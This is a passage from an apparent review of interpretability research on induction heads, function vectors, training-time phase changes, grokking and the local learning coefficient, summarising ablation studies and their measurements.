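The overall grade for large models therefore depends on timing, which the researchers measured much less precisely than in the small models. They saved a checkpoint of the small models about every 50 million tokens, or roughly 50 checkpoints in a window of 2.5 billion tokens. For the large models, they saved a checkpoint each time the number of training steps doubled. For most of these models, the checkpoints fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, with only one inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. If induction heads had formed at 2.5 billion tokens and in-context learning had improved at 4 billion, the two changes would have looked simultaneous.

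The researchers also trained each model only once, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so an unusual stretch of data could have set off the change in all of them. The books-only models make this less likely, and so do later experiments. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training texts with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training. Masking 95% of the training samples in the window when the heads normally emerge did not stop them from developing.

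Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on the length of the training texts and the number of texts per update, but not on the size of the model. Their formula for the number of training tokens before induction heads emerge is

N = T B^0.63 C^0.38

where B is the number of texts per update, C is their length in tokens, and T is a constant. Doubling B, for example, multiplies N by about 1.5. The timing was similar across three training runs from different random starting points.

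This makes an accident of the data unlikely, but it also makes the agreement between the 2022 models less impressive. The small and large models had the same context length and, early in training, processed about a million tokens per update, so by this formula they should all have formed induction heads at about the same time. Any other ability that depended on the same two settings would also have appeared at a similar time in all of them, even if it had nothing to do with induction heads.

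A single training run also can't show which details of a model would recur if it were trained again. The general function of induction heads recurs more reliably than the individual heads that carry it out. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three ordinary training runs of a model with 144 heads produced induction heads in 12 different places across the runs, and no head became an induction head in all three.

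Olsson and colleagues also mention two earlier results that seemed to conflict with their hypothesis. In one, removing every word except the nouns from the context sometimes improved prediction, although this should destroy many of the sequences that induction heads use. This happened only in models retrained on such texts, and the differences were small. In the other, an older type of network did better than transformers on artificial data meant to test in-context learning. The researchers suspected that the data didn't suit transformers.

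The most compelling alternative in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that other combinations of heads form during the same phase change. A small model has few heads available to form them, but a large one has hundreds or thousands. Beyond some size, these combinations could together account for more in-context learning than induction heads do. The timing measurements could then match those from a small model, where induction heads account for nearly all in-context learning. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to remove the induction heads from a large model and measure how much in-context learning remains.

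## Did later experiments confirm the claim about induction heads?

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing ablations on two large models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They scored every head for prefix matching and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

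They measured few-shot learning on artificial tasks that a model can't solve from memory. In one task, sequences that repeat two letters, such as "X H X H", have the label "Foo", and random sequences have the label "Bar". The model sees ten labelled sequences and then labels another. In a second task, the model sees 20 examples and then sorts pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal, into four groups.

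| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

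Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B lowered its accuracy on the letter task by up to 31.6 percentage points, most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. Results were similar on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing induction heads that made up 1% of all its heads reduced the benefit of having ten examples by 64%, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it by 12%.

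In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction requires. In the letter task, for example, the colon before the missing label could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. This hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads in Llama-3-8B, and usually more in InternLM2-20B. The result is consistent with the heads performing induction, but blocking attention to the labels would also disable a head that used them for another purpose.

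*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) applies the same idea to a behaviour that had seemed more sophisticated. Researchers place 16 words on a four-by-four grid and generate a text by repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour. After reading about 1,000 words of this text, Llama-3.1-8B gives roughly 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. Its average activations for the 16 words, reduced to two dimensions, also form a grid. Earlier researchers had proposed that the model builds this grid and uses it to predict the next word.

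Copying would be enough to make correct predictions, because any word that has followed "apple" before must be a neighbour of "apple". Removing the top four induction heads lowered accuracy to about 60%, and removing the top 32 lowered it to about 40%. With 32 random heads removed instead, accuracy was 85%. The map remained after the induction heads were removed, so having the map is not enough to make good predictions.

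Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the map as well as the predictions. The preceding word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix each word with one of its neighbours. A simple simulation took 16 random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbours, which was enough to produce a grid. This mixing doesn't explain why the model's map becomes clear only late in the text, since previous-token heads are active from the beginning.

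In all these tasks, the right answer, or at least the right label, normally appears earlier in the prompt. Few-shot learning also includes tasks where it doesn't.

### Function vectors

Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". An induction head can't copy "Cairo" from this prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals and apply that to Egypt.

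A **function vector** represents such a task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes how Todd and colleagues found function vectors in 2024. They added up the outputs of a small set of attention heads on few-shot prompts for one task. When they added the sum to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task.

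*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports tests on Gemma 2 2B with patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time, and adding the function vector raised this to 86%. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was about 0.5%.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt looked for the heads that carry these vectors, called function-vector heads, in three steps. They averaged a head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompts with the saved average:

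function-vector score = p(correct answer, output replaced) − p(correct answer, output unchanged)

If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 5% to 12%, the score for that prompt is 0.07. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks.

### Removing each kind of head separately

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads had function-vector scores that were similarly high.

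This correlation can make ablation results misleading. If a researcher removes many heads with high induction scores, some will also carry function vectors, and losing those may cause the damage. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second set of tests, in which they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa.

In the first set of tests, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. In the second set, for models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage. Removing either kind had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

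The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for where they attend on random text. Using separate tasks for selecting and testing the heads reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias can't explain why removing induction heads made so little difference.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that in three Pythia models, some function-vector heads support the correct answer and others oppose it. Removing the opposing heads improved accuracy in all six settings, so measuring the heads as one group can hide large effects in opposite directions.

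Crosbie and Shutova did not measure function-vector scores, so some of their induction heads may have carried function vectors. But the two kinds of head overlapped little or not at all in the 12 models, so overlap probably doesn't explain all of the damage Crosbie and Shutova found. The difference between the tasks probably matters more. A model can copy "Foo" from an earlier example, whereas many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require it to produce an answer that the examples don't contain.

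### Do function-vector heads need induction heads to develop?

Induction heads could still be essential during training even if a finished model no longer needs them for these tasks. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads after about 16,000 steps, or 34 billion tokens. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

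They proposed two explanations. Induction might be a stepping stone that a head abandons once it learns the better mechanism, or the heads might combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the finding that function-vector heads without much induction behaviour are important too.

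Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the dependence by training a model with much less incentive to copy. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens. For one, they ignored the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that completed a pair already seen in the text. After "Mira Voss met Mira", for example, the model got no training signal for predicting "Voss".

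At the end of training, this model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and there was no phase change. In a shorter control run, excluding the same number of tokens at random left copying almost intact, so having fewer training tokens doesn't explain the difference.

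The researchers then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a capital. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the model trained not to copy and 20.6% for the ordinary one. On some of these tasks, the right answer appears in the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the model trained not to copy scored 22.1% and the ordinary one scored 15.1%. Both models developed the ability at similar points in training. Function-vector heads still formed in the model trained not to copy, and its performance on these tasks depended on them.

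So models don't need a normal set of strong induction heads, or the usual phase change, to develop this kind of few-shot learning. They might still need some weaker form of prefix matching, which the method didn't eliminate. A model trained with a stricter version, which also excluded near-repetitions (52.5% of all tokens), scored only 12.8% on the tasks without answers to copy. That could mean copying matters, or that the model had lost too much useful training signal. Both models were weak at many tasks, with average scores of only 4–6% on word translation.

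### Two measures of in-context learning

The results disagree partly because researchers measured in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues used the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500 of ordinary text, while most later researchers used accuracy on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt used both measures on the same models. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the drop in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy. The difference between their effects on the drop in loss became smaller as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the drop in loss little more than removing random heads did.

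Ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases, so copying has a large effect on the average loss. Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only texts where copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500. The ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared, and its score did not differ significantly from that of the model trained not to copy. On all texts, the second model's score got worse during training even while it was learning to do few-shot tasks.

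A model can also show a larger drop in loss because its early predictions are worse. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a "looped" version that applies one block of layers twice. The looped model's loss fell more over the course of the text, but its predictions were still worse than the ordinary model's at the end. Even so, it did better on few-shot mathematics problems.

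Kapl and colleagues also studied a "grown" model, which starts with few layers and gains more by duplicating existing ones. Removing heads with high induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one. Duplicating layers had copied early induction heads throughout the grown model. The importance of induction heads therefore depends on how developers build and train a model, as well as its size and the task.

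### What has to form before the phase change

The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues saw does seem to come from induction, at least in small models. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated it in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by **clamping** activations. Throughout training, they set selected activations to the values they would have if one part of the mechanism already worked, while the rest of the model learned. If the abrupt change then becomes shorter or disappears, learning the clamped part must have contributed to it.

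The researchers used two-layer attention-only models. Each prompt contained two images with randomly assigned labels, followed by a third image of the same kind as one of the first two. For a long time the models chose the correct one of the two labels only half the time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose to almost 100%.

A toy calculation shows how several gradual processes can produce a sudden change. Suppose a model has to learn three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1. With the usual squared error, each training step changes a in proportion to

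(1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, a learns at a rate of about 0.01, which is very slow. As b and c grow, a learns faster, and the product suddenly rises. If a researcher clamps b and c at 1 from the start, the rate is 0.9, so a learns 90 times faster and there is no long plateau.

Singh and colleagues found three parts that interact in this way: passing on the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the label to the output. When they clamped the first part, the abrupt change took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they clamped two parts and left only matching or only copying to be learned, that part could form almost smoothly. Using more kinds of image delayed matching, and using more possible labels delayed copying. Earlier explanations had concentrated on matching and treated copying as easy.

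The experiment shows what causes the jump in a task that requires copying. Evidence from language models is consistent with this but suggests that the advantage is temporary. *What Survives the Reset* describes a model that was trained on some text before its main training. After 10 million words of the main training, its perplexity was 45% lower than that of a model starting from scratch, but after 300 million words it was only 1% lower. The paper also reports that transplanting just the induction circuit into an untrained model gave about 80% of the full benefit at 30 million words.

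Learning to infer a task can involve several changes. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same items. Each prompt showed four items with their labels, then a different item. Accuracy rose in three stages:

- **30–40%:** the model ignored the examples and used only the last item, so it couldn't tell which task it was doing.
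- **About 75%:** it also used the labels in the prompt, but not which item each belonged to.
- **100%:** it connected each item with its label and could identify the task.

The middle stage works by elimination. In a simpler version with two tasks, each item has two possible labels, and no two items share a label within a task. If one of the last item's possible labels already appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be right. With K items and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and the model otherwise guesses, which gives an accuracy of

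½ + 2/(K − 1)

The prediction is 79% for eight items and 56% for 32, and the trained models matched it closely. The middle stage may also explain why few-shot examples often help language models even when their labels are shuffled.

When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads instead of one, accuracy rose smoothly but the attention patterns still changed abruptly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the changes. In GPT2-XL, as in the small model's last stage, attention from labels to their examples was strongest in early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was strongest in later layers. This comparison of average attention patterns doesn't establish that the two models work by the same mechanisms.

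### What remains of the 2022 claim

The evidence now strongly supports the weaker claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models. They are especially important when the answer is in the prompt, including some cases that require matching categories instead of exact words. They also explain much of the sudden improvement in the 2022 measure. But later experiments don't establish that induction heads account for most of that measure in the largest models. The claim that they are the main source of few-shot learning has not held up.

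The original hypothesis allowed for heads that match abstract patterns, so more of it could hold under a broader definition of induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* cites a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector scores and scores for "symbolic induction", in which a head continues a pattern of abstract roles such as ABA. When researchers removed the symbolic induction heads after adding a function vector, accuracy on ABA fell from 86% to 65%, while accuracy on ABB stayed at 89%. The vector could therefore fully replace these heads' output for ABB, but only partly for ABA.

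However, the 2022 definition also required prefix matching on random tokens, which many function-vector heads do only weakly. Translation, one of the 2022 study's main examples of abstract induction, may also depend mostly on other heads. Şahin and colleagues cite research that found that separate "concept induction" circuits matter more for translation than ordinary induction circuits do.

Knowing when each head formed would not have been enough to show whether few-shot learning depended on induction heads or function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, which seems to support the original claim, but it kept rising as function-vector heads developed. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads during the phase change, so a researcher who tested only for prefix matching at that point would have put both groups in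 the same category. In the experiment by Şahin and colleagues, few-shot learning of new answers began at about the same time with and without the phase change.

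## What does the course of training reveal about internal structure?

The argument over induction heads depended heavily on the timing of changes during training, which couldn't settle it alone. Researchers can also use checkpoints to compare the order in which different models acquire abilities, follow a mechanism they already understand as it forms, or see what goes missing when they prevent a structure from forming. At each checkpoint, they can measure how freely the weights could vary without making the model worse.

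### The order in which abilities appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether different models learn the same things in the same order. They call this idea the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, "implicit" because nobody plans the order. They used about 20 checkpoints from each of ten open models, which had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and came from four families with different training data.

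The models attempted 91 tasks at every checkpoint. Of these, 53 were simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", combined simple operations. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold (80% in the main comparison).

For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early. Changes between upper and lower case followed, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder tasks.

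Some of this agreement may reflect which tasks are too hard for the models to learn, rather than the order in which they learn the rest. All the tasks a model never learned tie for last place in its ranking. If two models failed at the same half of the tasks and learned the other half in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.86. These ties probably don't explain all of the agreement, because the average correlation was also 0.86 with a threshold of 50%, which leaves fewer tasks unlearned.

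The correlation depends heavily on how "learned" is defined. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and to 0.08 for one pair of models. They think this definition is misleading for weak models, since a model that never gets above 10% on a task would "learn" it at 8%. So the shared order concerns when models become competent at a task and doesn't extend to when each model makes most of its own progress.

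The researchers also expected a combined task to appear no earlier than its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combined task came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. Those three all involved picking out a first letter. Either the models solved these combined tasks in some other way, or the test of the simple skill was harder than the skill itself.

Later abilities may not depend on earlier ones, even if models always learn them in the same order. Models learn to copy before they can name capitals, but when Şahin and colleagues trained a model with much less incentive to copy, it learned tasks like naming capitals about as well as an ordinary model. An ability may come early just because it is easy to learn and useful for predicting a lot of text. To test for dependence, researchers have to block the earlier ability and see whether the later one still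 appears.

Liu and colleagues also connected the learning curves to the models' internals. They extracted a vector for each task from the model's activations, using function vectors or a similar method. They then predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop, without using any measurements of that task during training:

predicted accuracy at time t = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ(t)

Here aᵢ(t) is the accuracy on another task i at time t, and the weights wᵢ depend on how similar the tasks' vectors are. The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

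This R² is a squared correlation, so it measures how well the shape of the predicted curve matches the actual one and ignores differences in height. A predicted rise from 0 to 40% could match an actual rise from 0 to 80% perfectly. The average error in predicted accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. Many of the combined tasks also closely resemble others in the set, such as writing a plural in capitals and writing it in lower case. When the researchers used only simple tasks for the predictions, the average error grew by 13.5 points. The result links what a model represents to how it learned, but it doesn't identify the mechanism for any task.

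The checkpoints were also roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so the whole induction phase change would fit between two of them. Pythia has an unusually large number of public checkpoints, 154 per model, but after step 512 they come only at every thousandth step, or about every 2 billion tokens. Only one of them falls within the window that Olsson and colleagues gave for the phase change, and most of their own large models also had only one checkpoint in that window.

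Comparing different models also doesn't show how much the order varies by chance. To measure that, researchers need several runs of the same model with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and often how the data is shuffled. If two such runs agreed no better than two models from different families, the choice of training data would hardly affect the order. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes and reports that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

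### Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

A network can keep changing internally for a long time before its answers improve. The clearest example is **grokking**, in which a network memorises its training examples early and begins to handle new ones only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data.

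The finished network adds numbers by rotating around circles, like the network that Yip and colleagues analysed later, and it uses five frequencies. The researchers wrote the logits as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which let them separate the rotation mechanism from everything else the network does. They then calculated two losses at each point in training:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the waves that belong to the rotation mechanism are left. It falls as the mechanism forms.
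- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are missing. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so the loss stays low while the network relies on memory and rises when it comes to rely on the mechanism.

| Passes through the training data | Training loss | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
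| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The mechanism had therefore formed well before the network could answer new pairs correctly. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers. Suppose that, for a new pair, the mechanism adds 5 to the logit of the right answer while memorisation adds 8 to a wrong one, so the network gets the pair wrong. Once memorisation adds only 4, the network gets the pair right, although the mechanism hasn't changed.

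There is good evidence for this account beyond the timing. Removing any of the five frequencies from the finished network makes it much worse, and removing everything else lowers its loss by 70%. The researchers attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero and so favours the mechanism, which needs smaller weights than memorisation. The network took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and it never grokked without weight decay or a similar pressure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another experiment in which researchers induced or prevented grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights.

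Networks trained from five different random seeds all grokked, and the researchers found similar phases in networks of other sizes. But they could calculate the two losses only after working out which frequencies the finished network used, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come. Such measures work well for explaining how a known mechanism formed, but researchers can't construct them until they know the mechanism.

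### Suppressing a structure during training

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another with "builds". The researchers scored how much of a sentence's grammatical structure they could recover from these attention patterns.

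This score rose suddenly during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model abruptly improved on a grammar test that requires it to rank a correct sentence above a slightly altered, incorrect one.

Some sudden jumps in performance come only from how researchers score a task. If an answer needs five correct tokens in a row, a model that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy on each token goes from 8% to 59% accuracy on the whole answer. Scoring doesn't explain the jumps that Chen and colleagues found, because those jumps also appeared in continuous measures.

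The specialised heads formed before the grammatical ability appeared, which suggested that they made it possible. But across runs with different random seeds, those with more of this structure weren't better at the task. Removing the heads from a finished model wouldn't have settled the question either, because a structure can lose its purpose during training while other parts of the network remain adjusted to it. Removing it would then still do damage.

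The researchers therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss:

L = L(missing words) + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Attention between linked words | Loss on missing words | Grammar test | General language tasks |
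|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the researchers penalised this attention throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared, and the model did worse on the grammar test. The penalty also made the model worse in general, but that isn't enough to explain the result. Models rewarded for this attention were even worse at predicting missing words, yet their grammar scores didn't suffer.

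Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the penalty deprives the model of information as well as preventing heads from specialising, because it discourages a word from attending to the words that matter most to its grammar. The effect was also limited, as the penalised model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over the 0.50 that guessing would score on the grammar test. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but accept that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of it.

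The timing of the penalty also mattered. Lifting it after 3,000 steps produced slightly better models than ordinary training, but the advantage faded in longer runs. Under the penalty, the loss had a different sudden drop at around 6,000 steps, which the researchers attribute to a competing strategy. Lifting the penalty during that drop produced the worst models on every measure. When they kept the penalty much longer, the usual jump in grammatical structure never came. Two structures can evidently compete during training, and the one that forms early can keep the other out, which the researchers couldn't have learned by watching an ordinary training run.

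### How freely the weights can vary

The methods described so far require researchers to know which ability, mechanism or structure they are looking for. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of statistical models, provides a measure that doesn't require this. The measure uses the fact that there are usually many ways to change a network's weights without changing its predictions.

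The **local learning coefficient** measures how much of this freedom a trained network has. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above that of the trained network. As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. In some cases there is an additional logarithmic factor.

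In a network with a single weight w, whose best value is 0, a loss of w² stays below ε as long as w is between −ε^½ and ε^½. This interval has length 2ε^½, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^¼ and λ is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A weight with no effect on the loss adds 0 to λ.

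When the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their contributions add up. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has a coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, however many unused weights the network has. The coefficient is a kind of count of the weights that affect the loss, with each counting for at most 1/2. It doesn't measure how steeply the loss rises, since w² and 100w² both have a coefficient of 1/2.

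Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling weights w near the trained weights w* and averaging how much the loss L rises:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w*))

Here n is the number of training examples and β is 1/ln n. The probability of sampling a particular w is proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

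The first part makes samples with a low loss more likely, and the second keeps the samples close to w*, with γ controlling how close. In practice, a program starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small training step, adds random noise and pulls the weights slightly back towards w*. When the pull is negligible, the formula gives the right answers for the single weight. If the loss is w², the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

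The theory also gives a reason to expect sudden changes. In Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings of the weights against the data, the region that wins is approximately the one with the smallest value of

nL + λ ln n

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 20. Bayesian learning favours the first region up to about 9,100 examples and the second beyond that, so more data shifts the preference towards a more accurate but more complex solution. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian learning, so this is a reason to use the coefficient, but it doesn't guarantee that networks develop this way.

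Researchers can check the measure against exact values in very small networks. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a network that has to store up to six features in two dimensions. Going from five features to six fixes three more parameters and raises the coefficient by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage:

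| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

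Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the induction circuit also began to use the same parts of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction.

The method located the formation of induction heads without any information about what they are, and runs with other random seeds gave similar stages. But the researchers matched the stages to changes by checking many measures, and with enough measures, at least one is likely to change in any period. They call the study preliminary evidence and leave establishing a causal link to future work. The title of the version published in 2025 has "and" in place of "Drives".

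The coefficient fell between 6,500 and 8,500 steps, as if the model had become simpler, and Hoogland and colleagues couldn't say why. They could better explain a fall in a second transformer, which learned to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. That fall came late in training, while many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. The predictions became insensitive to many of the network's other weights, which would no longer count towards the coefficient. During the same period, the network got worse at handling unusually large inputs.

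The definition strictly applies only at a local minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training hasn't reached. The researchers still got stable estimates by keeping the samples close to the current weights. The calculations took about 200 hours on an A100 processor, even for this very small model. A version that needed less computation, used for the additional runs, took about two hours per run on Google's TPU processors.

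*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measures the coefficient for one head at a time, varying that head's weights while the others stay fixed, because a single number for the whole model can't show which part is changing. In the same kind of two-layer model, the heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged, with distinctive patterns for different types of head. Researchers can also calculate the coefficient on a particular kind of text to see what a head has specialised in.

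### How the model would respond to different data

A related measure starts from the training data. Let ⟨O⟩ be the average of some property O of the network over sampled weights near the trained ones, and let h be a small change in the mixture of training data. The **susceptibility** is

χ = d⟨O⟩/dh

For example, if 1% more computer code in the data would raise ⟨O⟩ by 0.03, the susceptibility is about 3. Researchers can estimate this by sampling around the existing model, without retraining it for every possible change. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses the term in its title to mean discovering a network's internal structure in this way.

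*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. The researchers calculated a list of susceptibilities for each of 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar lists. The groups included words that start sentences, ends of sentences, mathematical notation and code syntax. The paper reports that this structure persists in models of other sizes. Tokens in one group affect the model in similar ways, which may point to shared machinery, but the grouping doesn't reveal what that machinery computes.

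If susceptibilities describe real connections between data and structure, researchers should be able to use them to choose data that produces the structure they want. *Patterning* (2026) develops this idea, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies it to a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. Reward models can pick up biases, such as a preference for long answers. The method estimates which training examples contribute to a bias, changes their weight in the data, and retrains the model. Retraining tests susceptibilities more strictly than a match in timing does, because they have to predict the effect of a change that hasn't happened yet.

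### Comparing the geometry with a known circuit

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that in the Pythia models, estimates of the coefficient closely track how far researchers can compress the model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that work of this kind has reached a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. But in models of this size, no one had compared the measurements with a mechanism identified by another method.

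Ji, Wang and Sun made such a comparison in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using all 154 checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets of several types in the right order. They first used ablations and other standard methods to identify a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers. Removing the directions that the circuit uses to track open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions hardly affected it.

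They also found a problem with the usual way of estimating the coefficient. With standard settings, the sampling program moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples didn't describe the immediate surroundings of the trained model. When they made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull itself. They designed a different procedure that keeps the samples where the predictions hardly change. In that region, the average rise in loss came almost entirely from ordinary curvature, like that of w², and hardly at all from terms like w⁴.

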